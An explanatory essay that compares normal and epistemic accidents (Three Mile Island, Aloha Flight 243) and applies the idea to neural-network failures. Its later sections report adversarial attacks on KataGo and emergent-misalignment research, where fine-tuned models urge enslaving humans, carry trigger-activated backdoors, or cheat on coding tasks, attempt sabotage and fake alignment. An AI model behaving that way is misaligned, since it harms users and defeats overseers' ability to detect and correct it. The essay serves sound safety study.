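Several people had foreseen the part of the Three Mile Island sequence that destroyed the core, though nobody had foreseen the maintenance tag. The closed feedwater valves, which appear in Downer's summary of Perrow's account, delayed the emergency feedwater by eight minutes and added to the confusion, but did not significantly affect the outcome. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow accepts that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he thinks one would eventually have happened even if it had. Three Mile Island cannot settle whether he is right, because it does not show what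 happens when a company does try hard.

### Can good organisations escape?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have very good safety records even though the work is demanding and mistakes can kill. Their approach, known as high-reliability theory, looks for what such organisations have in common.

The Berkeley researchers disagreed with Perrow partly over who should be in charge. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to respond to unexpected events, while a tightly coupled system needs central control because one operator's action quickly affects everyone else. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. The researchers reported that aircraft carrier crews do both by following rank when things are quiet and deferring to whoever has the relevant skill when the pace rises.

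The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to add a backup, such as a spare pump or a second valve, but Perrow argues that each addition creates new interactions and so can make a normal accident more likely (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). At Three Mile Island, the emergency feedwater system was a backup, and its closed valves gave the operators another problem to diagnose.

A good safety record does not refute Perrow, because an organisation that suffers a disaster once in 500 years on average has a 90% chance of getting through any 50 years without one. This also makes his theory hard to test. It is more useful to ask how far good management can reduce the risk. Davis-Besse suggests that it can reduce it greatly, because a clear instruction to other plants might have saved the core at Three Mile Island. Perrow's argument requires only that management cannot eliminate the risk,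 and nothing in the Berkeley research contradicts that.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has objected that the theory applies to few accidents and offers little help in preventing them. Perrow would grant the first point, since he excluded the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters from the theory and said that most accidents are not of this kind. Downer replies to the second that it is useful to know in advance that some accidents cannot be prevented, because the only complete protection against them is not to build certain systems. This helps a government deciding whether to license a new type of plant, but Hopkins's second objection is partly right because it helps the manager of an existing plant much less.

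### When a sound belief is false

Perrow thought accidents outside his category could in principle be foreseen. If a single part fails in a known way, he reasoned, better tests or inspections ought to have caught the problem. Other sociologists of disaster mostly agreed, including Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan, who tried to explain why organisations miss warnings or get used to them. Downer thinks all of them were too optimistic about tests.

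No test can reproduce everything that will happen to a machine in use, so engineers have to decide which conditions matter. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, calls this the problem of relevance. Engineers choose the conditions using a theory of how the machine works, which is often the theory they are trying to test. If they believe that salt air has no effect on a joint, they will test the joint in dry air, and the result cannot show that they were wrong. A belief can therefore have good evidence behind it and still be false. Downer adds the premise that some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and concludes that some accidents, called epistemic accidents, must result from false beliefs that were reasonable at the time.

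One of Downer's examples is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami overwhelmed the flood defences in 2011. The designers had based the defences on the largest earthquake that seismologists then thought possible, and the regulators had checked them with models that contained the same assumption. He concedes that seismology had arguably moved on by 2011, which weakens the example because the operator could have reconsidered the design.

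A false belief may do no harm if a safety margin happens to cover it, and engineers may discover the error before anyone is hurt, as they did on the Millennium Bridge. They are very unlikely to be so lucky every time, but we cannot tell from this argument how often they are not. Downer's most detailed case is an aircraft that lost part of its roof.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board was levelling off at 24,000 feet between the Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, and eight people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the front rows of passengers sitting in the open air.

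An airliner's skin stretches slightly each time the cabin is pressurised and relaxes when the pressure is released. Over thousands of flights this causes fatigue, the slow growth of cracks in metal under repeated loads. Boeing had designed the 737 expecting its skin to crack sometimes. Its engineers divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. When a crack reached a strap it was supposed to change direction, so that a flap of skin would fold outwards and let the air escape without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, a figure based on the damage a broken engine blade might do.

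The engineers had good evidence for this belief. *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, by the Boeing engineer Maclin, describes how the company drove guillotine blades through pressurised panels, and how the 737's design frequently tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches. In fatigue tests of the earlier 707, cracks formed naturally at many neighbouring rivets and joined up, but the skin still opened in a safe flap. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made only 89,680 flights.

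The fuselage most probably failed at a lap joint, where the edge of one sheet of skin overlaps the next by about three inches. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, three rows of rivets held the sheets together, but a layer of glue between them was supposed to carry the load from the cabin pressure. Workers had to keep the glue at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before they applied it, and it bonded badly if it gathered condensation or began to set too early. On some aircraft, moisture then got into the gaps, corroded the metal and forced the sheets further apart.

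Once the glue had failed, the rivets carried the load. To make the rivet heads lie flush, Boeing had cut tapered holes through the full thickness of the upper sheet, which was only 0.036 inches (about 0.9 mm) thick. This left a knife edge around each hole. Stress concentrated there, and small cracks began to grow at one rivet after another. Engineers call this multiple-site damage.

Such cracks can join suddenly. Suppose the rivets are an inch apart and each has a short crack on either side. A 40-inch stretch of the joint then contains no crack as long as an inch, but only narrow strips of metal hold it together. When one strip breaks, its neighbours must carry its load and may break in turn. The tear straps offer less protection because the metal beyond each strap is already cracked. Maclin reports later tests in which a lap joint opened in a safe flap when the surrounding metal was sound.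 When the engineers added many small cuts along the rivet line, a similar joint failed explosively from a crack of about 20 inches. Cracks of less than 0.03 inches at every hole were enough to weaken a joint significantly.

Before the accident, engineers expected inspectors to find fatigue cracks in time, because they thought no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. This was a reasonable estimate of how fast cracks grow. From a fatigue test of a retired 737, Boeing calculated that on an aircraft making 3,000 flights a year, cracks would be detectable for about 12 years before they joined, or six years if the glue had failed completely. But inspectors had to find the cracks while they were still small, since there might be no long crack to see until the joint was about to give way. Inspection also seemed less urgent because engineers believed that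 torn skin would flap open safely. Boeing left the thin skin out of a special inspection programme for ageing aircraft because it expected a rupture to be obvious and harmless.

### The airline's share of the blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, gave a more ordinary explanation. It named the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the failed glue and the fatigue damage. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) lists what the airline already knew. Boeing had warned in 1974 that flying for long with failed glue would lead to fatigue cracks. Aloha itself reported the first such crack in service in 1984, and had found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, in the same joint that later failed on Flight 243. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting all the lap joints, but the FAA made this compulsory for only two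 of them, which did not include the joint that failed.

Aloha's inspections were also poor. Its flights were so short that its aircraft went through pressure cycles about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed, and it split its main structural inspection into 52 work packages done over eight years. An inspector who looked for cracks on the accident aircraft had received two hours of formal training in how to find them. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets and flaking paint on almost every 737 in the fleet. One passenger remembered seeing a crack in the fuselage as she boarded Flight 243, but she had not told the crew.

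Downer answers that American accident reports customarily assign blame and that any airline's maintenance looks messy under close investigation. He adds that Aloha said it had complied with every FAA requirement. He also argues that the cracks were no warning to people who did not know what they meant. The FAA partly supports him. It says that the joint's history of corrosion and cracking was widely known but that its implications were not fully understood.

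Even so, Downer goes too far in saying that the accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable. The mechanics could have seen that the joints were in bad condition without a new theory of fatigue, and the NTSB judged that the damage was technically detectable. Better maintenance would probably have saved the aircraft, although the belief that the skin would flap open safely would still have been false. That belief is a better example of what Downer has in mind. Boeing had tested it repeatedly, and the half-fuselage test had probably failed to reveal the error because the glue on the test section was good. The belief also made the airline's negligence more dangerous, because everyone expected a missed crack to end in a harmless flap.

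Downer says that his argument would stand even if Aloha turned out to be a poor example. That is true of his claim that epistemic accidents exist, but finding out how common they are requires real cases, and most will be as mixed as this one.

### Recurrence and learning

Downer compares normal and epistemic accidents on five properties.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No, because there are too many possible combinations | No, because the false belief looks sound |
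| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Is the same accident likely to recur? | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| Does it challenge engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it teach engineers much? | Little beyond the fact that such accidents happen | Yes |

The causes explain the difference in recurrence. A one-in-a-billion combination that wrecks a plant this year still has only a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring next year, but a false belief affects every machine built on it. Boeing had used the glued joint on the first 291 or so 737s, and Downer thinks that if Flight 243 had not failed when it did, another aircraft of similar age would soon have failed in the same way. Such a repeat had happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954 and another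 in April, before investigators had identified fatigue as the cause.

An accident that is likely to recur is also worth learning from, because the lesson will apply to other aircraft. After the Aloha accident, the FAA required manufacturers to show, through fatigue tests on full-scale structures, that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's intended life. It also ordered airlines to replace parts of the old lap joints. Downer thinks engineers learn much less from a normal accident, because they learn nothing new about valves from one that sticks and are unlikely to meet the same combination of failures again.

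Three Mile Island does not fit this contrast well, because whether an accident has recurred depends on how specifically one describes it. An accident involving the maintenance tag may never happen again, but one in which a relief valve stuck, the water level rose and operators cut back the pumps had happened at two plants within 18 months. Engineers could also learn from the accident that indicators in any control room should show a valve's position, not just the signal it has received. The industry changed its training and equipment afterwards. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* calls these changes useful but minor, because they left the complexity and tight coupling in place.

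An epistemic accident is a fundamental surprise in Lanir's sense, but a normal accident is harder to classify. Each fault in a normal accident is familiar, so the maker of a failed valve is hardly surprised, but the operators discover that their whole understanding of the plant was wrong.

### New technology

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have gone beyond established theory and have little experience to correct them. His example is an aircraft panel made of a new composite material. Perrow's theory gives no reason to worry about the panel, because it is a single object with no moving parts. But engineers, who have watched aluminium age for decades, have not yet seen how the new material behaves after 30 years of use. Downer thinks this is why aircraft makers were slow to adopt composites despite their advantages.

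Perrow, by contrast, counted new materials among the reasons that flying had become safer. The two views are compatible, because a stronger material can reduce the risks that engineers already understand while adding others that they cannot yet estimate.

Innovation is difficult to measure, as Downer admits, and even small innovations can cause trouble. The 737 was a conventional aluminium aircraft from an experienced manufacturer, but Boeing had given it a thinner skin than its earlier jets and relied on a glue that its workers could not apply consistently.

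## How neural networks fail in unexpected ways

A test on held-out data can mislead a neural network's developers, much as Boeing's test of a well-glued fuselage misled its engineers. The held-out examples usually come from the same hospitals, cameras or websites as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how the network will handle anything else.

A network can also fail on the kind of material it was trained on. An opponent can construct an input that makes it fail, and extra training on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Developers now routinely check for some of these failures, but the second kind still surprised AI safety researchers in 2025.

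### When the data change

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that a learning procedure with enough data can provably approach the lowest achievable error if the training examples and later cases are drawn at random from the same source. They add that real data seldom satisfy this assumption completely. Any distribution shift between training and use removes the guarantee.

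A network's accuracy can drop in use partly because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a network classifies photographs of the retina, and is correct for 95% of pictures from one camera and 60% from another. If nine in ten test pictures come from the first camera, the network scores 91.5%. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, the same network scores 63.5%. A developer who had measured accuracy separately for each camera could have predicted this drop, but could not tell from those two figures how the network would perform with a third camera.

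D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much accuracy image classifiers lost when pictures changed in ways that give people little trouble. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out ImageNet pictures but 25.9% on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Heavy pixelation of the ImageNet pictures reduced accuracy to 19.7%, and a severe change of contrast reduced it to 9.1%.

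The drop on ObjectNet somewhat overstates the effect of unusual settings. ObjectNet shares only 113 of its classes with ImageNet, and these seem to be harder than average, since the 50 networks disagreed more often about them even on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 52.0% on ObjectNet, so scale helped but did not close the gap. These figures are old and should not be used to estimate the error rates of current systems.

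By 2025 distribution shift was a standard item on lists of risks. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely at the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a system's performance may drift as its input data change or its sensors wear out. They want developers to recheck the system periodically after it enters service, because the initial approval can go out of date.

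Distribution shift is a known failure mode, so an engineer does not have to revise any basic belief when a network does badly with a new camera. The size of the drop in performance is still hard to predict. A bridge designer can calculate how much more a deck will bend under a heavier lorry, but no comparable formula exists for how many more mistakes a network will make with a different lens.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

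Sometimes a network bases its answers on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink in a photograph was good evidence of cancer. But a network meant to help with diagnosis has to work before any doctor has marked the skin.

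A held-out test cannot expose this shortcut, because the test photographs contain ink too. The test may even favour the shortcut, because the doctors might have felt the lesion or known the patient's history. The ink would then carry information that the rest of the picture lacked, and a network that ignored it would score lower. To find the problem, a tester must first suspect the ink, then test the network on photographs of harmless lesions with ink and cancerous lesions without it.

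Researchers still run into shortcuts when they build AI safety tools. Several groups have trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect deception. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two such probes on entirely honest text. They argue that probes often respond to things that tend to accompany deception, such as villainous characters, role play or a negative tone. The developers of the two probes had acknowledged that the probes might be detecting deception as a topic. A probe with this fault would raise false alarms over a crime novel and could miss a lie told in a cheerful tone.

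Gupta and colleagues could design their test because shortcuts are a familiar problem. The particular cue a network relies on is still unexpected, because nobody can list in advance every feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in millions of examples.

### Equal scores, different networks

The network learned to rely on the ink, a misleading cue, because doing so improved its performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues described a different problem, in which a good solution fits the data but so do worse ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

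They introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which they remain infectious. At the beginning almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people, I, grows according to

dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I

Early case counts therefore reveal the difference β − 1/D and nothing more. Suppose that it is 0.1 a day, so that cases double every seven days. The disease might have β = 0.3 and D = 5, or β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly. The largest share of the population that will be ill at one time is

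1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

which comes to 6% if people are infectious for 5 days and 30% if they are infectious for 20. A forecaster who judged the two versions by their fit to the early data would have no reason to prefer either, though a hospital would need five times as many beds under one as under the other. Epidemiologists get round the problem by bringing in outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

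A neural network has millions of unknown numbers instead of two, so the data leave much more undetermined. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about half a point apart on ordinary pictures and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was also almost no help in predicting which networks did well on damaged pictures.

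D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

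They also fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the standard test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their judgements and human ones. The researchers then checked, for many occupations, whether each version treated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and the real proportion of women in each occupation was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. Strong reliance on gender was therefore not necessary for accuracy, since versions that relied on it much less scored about as well.

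As a check, a developer can train several networks that differ only in their random seeds and give them all a harder test. If they all fail in the same way, the data or the design is probably at fault. If some pass, the developer can keep those, or add training that favours whatever they do right.

Underspecification also breaks an assumption that engineers make about manufactured goods, that what they learn from one copy applies to the rest. A retrained network may have the same design, data and test score as the old one and still fail on different cases. (The same finished network may also answer a question differently from one run to the next, which is a separate problem.)

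Before 2020, many developers assumed that networks with equal scores were interchangeable, which the finding contradicted. Developers now know of this failure mode and how to check for it, but the check is expensive for large models. A laboratory can afford to train 50 small image classifiers, but hardly 50 copies of its largest language model.

### Why many tiny changes add up

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a network fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues showed that small changes to a picture could make a network mislabel a lion it had previously recognised, for example as a library, according to Portside's *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a reprint of a 2019 Nature feature. A person still sees a lion in the altered picture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said researchers had always known that networks made stupid mistakes,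 but this was "a type of mistake we would not have imagined would happen".

A very simple classifier shows how it can happen. The classifier multiplies each brightness value in the picture, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the score s is positive, the answer is "lion", and otherwise it is "library". Suppose an attacker may change each brightness value by no more than a tiny amount ε. The most damaging method is to darken the values that have positive weights and brighten those that have negative ones, so that every change lowers the score. The total fall is

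ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm

where m is the average size of a weight. The fall is proportional to n, the number of values in the picture.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, three for each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, one step is about 0.004, too small a change for anyone to notice. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing every value by one step in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 5.9. A picture that scored 3 for "lion" now scores −2.9 and is classified as "library". In a picture with only 100 values, the same attack would lower the score by 0.004, too little to change the classification.

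Random changes of the same size are almost harmless, because about half of them raise the score and half lower it. If the weights are all of similar size, what remains after they cancel is typically

εm√n

or about 0.015 in this example, which is 388 times smaller than the effect of the attack. A developer who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that it had an enormous safety margin. Neural networks are more complicated than this classifier, but their scores often change in a nearly straight line over such small distances, so the same reasoning applies. The attacker works out how steeply the score rises or falls with each brightness value and uses the slopes in place of the weights.

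Developers can add adversarial pictures to the training data, which helps against attacks of that type but may leave the network weaker against others. Kapusta and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the recognised difficulties of military AI and call for tests in which people try to fool the system. Neural network researchers are no longer surprised that such inputs exist, but many had reason to hope that a strong enough system, trained against a strong enough opponent, would not be vulnerable to them.

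### A weak player that beat KataGo

The board game Go seemed a good place to look for an exception. Programs such as KataGo learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, which should expose any obvious weakness. An idealised version of this process provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it played much better than any human.

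Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

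They repeated the training against the protected program and obtained an adversary that used an entirely different method. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary played moves that led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. A human player would have seen the danger. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

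The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play far beyond human strength. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched so much that each move would take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary was not a good player, and human amateurs could beat it.

People can also use the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving KataGo nine free stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been available since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know,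 nobody had exploited the weakness before.

Shortcut learning is a more plausible explanation for this failure than the argument about tiny changes, which cannot explain it because a player can't move a stone by a fraction of a point. KataGo might have learned a simple method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which works for nearly every shape that occurs when it plays itself but fails for rings. If large rings hardly ever occur in those games, training does little to correct this method.

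### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. KataGo was soon beating the original adversary almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also trained their own version to resist such attacks, over nine rounds against an adversary that was retrained each time.

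| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
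| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defended versions did well against attacks they had trained on but badly against new ones. The new adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. Most of the successful attacks were still rings with a slightly different shape or different stones inside, and a human who knew about rings would have handled them all equally easily. The "gift" attack was a new kind, which induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeated positions to stop it from recovering.

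The defences increased the computation needed to find an attack, and some attacks became much less effective when KataGo searched further ahead. Wang and colleagues thought that far more training of this kind might eventually make the computation needed impractical. However, human players learn to avoid the ring attack once somebody explains it, whereas KataGo had trained on a great many examples without learning the general idea.

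Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. The Go programs known to be vulnerable all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to deal with certain shapes.

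A later design suggests that the network's structure matters after all. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This network recognised rings more accurately, and the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, KataGo's own defence looked even better against the original adversary, until researchers trained a new adversary that beat it.

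The defeat of KataGo was a fundamental surprise to anyone who had assumed that a program stronger than every human would avoid mistakes no human would make. Researchers no longer assume this, but they still cannot predict which mistake a new adversary will find. For example, nothing in the ring attacks suggested that the gift attack would work.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

After a language model's main training, developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. They expect this to change mainly the behaviour they are training for. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, reported an exception, which they named emergent misalignment.

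Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws, and none dealt with ethics or politics. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it also sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband should bake him muffins containing antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never gave such answers.

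The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes control experiments that ruled out some simple explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A model trained on the same insecure answers also showed none when the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. The insecure-code model had not simply lost its safety training, because it refused harmful requests much more often than a model that researchers had deliberately trained to comply.

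In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's request. The model then behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Other researchers soon produced stronger effects by training models on bad advice. A group at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on the same three kinds of advice gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts on other subjects.

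In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. They also produced it by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a score for each. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, they suspect the training strengthened something already present in the model.

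To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 most promising features among those whose activity had increased, and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

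*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. This would explain why the misaligned answers sound so much like a film villain's.

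### How large is the effect, and why does it happen?

The published misalignment rates are less precise than they appear. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and Gupta and colleagues found that the same set of answers could score from 3.7% to 12.9% misaligned, depending on the judge and on how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular opinions about art and design led to 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on crude toilet humour led to 4.5%.

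The first of these rates happens to equal the rate Betley's group reported for insecure code on its larger set of questions. The two are not directly comparable, because the models and scoring differed, and the controls in the original experiment showed no misalignment. Rates of 27% to 40% are also far too high to be a scoring artefact. But a rate of around 5% means little unless the researchers have also fine-tuned the same model on harmless data.

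Researchers disagree about how many models are susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently across training runs with different seeds. Consistency across seeds is a demanding standard, and an effect that appears under only some seeds may be underspecified. A developer who trains such a model once could still get a misaligned one.

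Researchers also disagree about the cause, though their explanations could all be partly right. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model learned earlier, and the experiments with features support this view. Others emphasise the intention that the examples imply, which fits the finding that models stayed harmless when the users in the examples asked for insecure code in order to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work arguing for a third explanation, that a general shift towards bad behaviour is a more stable solution in training, and fits the training examples better, than a shift confined to the task.

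Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for the training-based explanation. They varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to look for a version that learned the task equally well but behaved better outside it. They found no strong example.

### Did anyone expect it?

Because researchers often say after a discovery that they had seen it coming, Betley's group asked AI safety researchers, before publication, to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. They rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding". The group had been studying whether models could describe their own behaviour, and investigated further after the insecure-code model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

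Emergent misalignment was therefore a fundamental surprise in 2025. It contradicted the belief that training a model on a narrow task mostly affects its behaviour on that task. A tester who held that belief had no reason to ask a coding model about its wishes or for marriage advice.

Expectations changed quickly. Anthropic and Redwood Research later reported that a model which learned to cheat on real programming tasks also attempted sabotage and pretended to be better aligned than it was. The OpenAI group had obtained a milder result from cheating on coding tasks, with more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the Anthropic study, thezvi writes that several results the study presents as surprising were not. This is one blogger's opinion in hindsight, but it would have been hard to hold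 before Betley's experiment.

Researchers have also begun to predict emergent misalignment. The OpenAI group found that activity in the toxic-persona feature sometimes rose before misalignment showed up in a model's answers, so developers could use it as an early warning. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict, with considerable success, which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers now know to test for emergent misalignment, but without an agreed explanation they still have to fine-tune a model to find out whether a new set of examples will cause it.

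The available repairs do not make testing easier. As far as its tests could show, the OpenAI group removed the misalignment from its insecure-code model with only about 200 harmless examples. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three remedies that developers use. All three left some misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts, and some of the prompts that triggered it were innocent.

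## When a surprise is a warning of danger

The early heaving of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge seemed harmless, but it contradicted the theory that the designers had used to calculate how much wind the bridge could withstand. Any behaviour that contradicts a design model is a warning, even if it does no damage, because the safety margin was calculated from the same model and may also be wrong.

### How much one observation should count

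Suppose engineers put the chance that a bridge's design model is seriously wrong at 1%. The bridge then does something that has a probability of 0.001 if the model is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the model is wrong:

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.002 / 0.00299 ≈ 67%

Of 100,000 such bridges, 1,000 have a wrong model, and 200 of those behave oddly. The other 99,000 have a correct model, and 99 of those behave oddly. So 200 of the 299 bridges that behave oddly, or 67%, have a wrong model.

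Suppose the bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in a given year if the model is right, and a one-in-a-hundred chance if it is wrong. Before the observation, the overall chance of collapse was about one in 10,000, nearly all of it because the model might be wrong. After the observation, it is about one in 150, even though no part of the bridge has bent or cracked.

An event is a warning when it is much more probable if the model is wrong than if the model is right. In the bridge example, the ratio between these probabilities is 200 to 1. Improbability alone is not enough. The exact pattern in which raindrops land on the deck is extremely improbable, but it is equally improbable whether or not the model is right, so engineers learn nothing about the model from it.

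Engineers also have to consider that a surprising reading may come from a faulty sensor. If there is a 5% chance that the sensor is broken, and a broken sensor gives such a reading one time in ten, then a broken sensor is the most likely explanation, at 63%. The chance that the model is wrong is only 25%. If the engineers test the sensor and find that it works, the chance that the model is wrong rises to 68%.

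The 0.2 is the least certain number in the calculation. Engineers can work out what their model predicts, but the model could be wrong in countless ways, most of which nobody has thought of. A rough figure is often enough, though. If the true value were 0.02, the chance that the model is wrong would still rise from 1% to 17%, which is ample reason to investigate.

### When a network scores worse than expected

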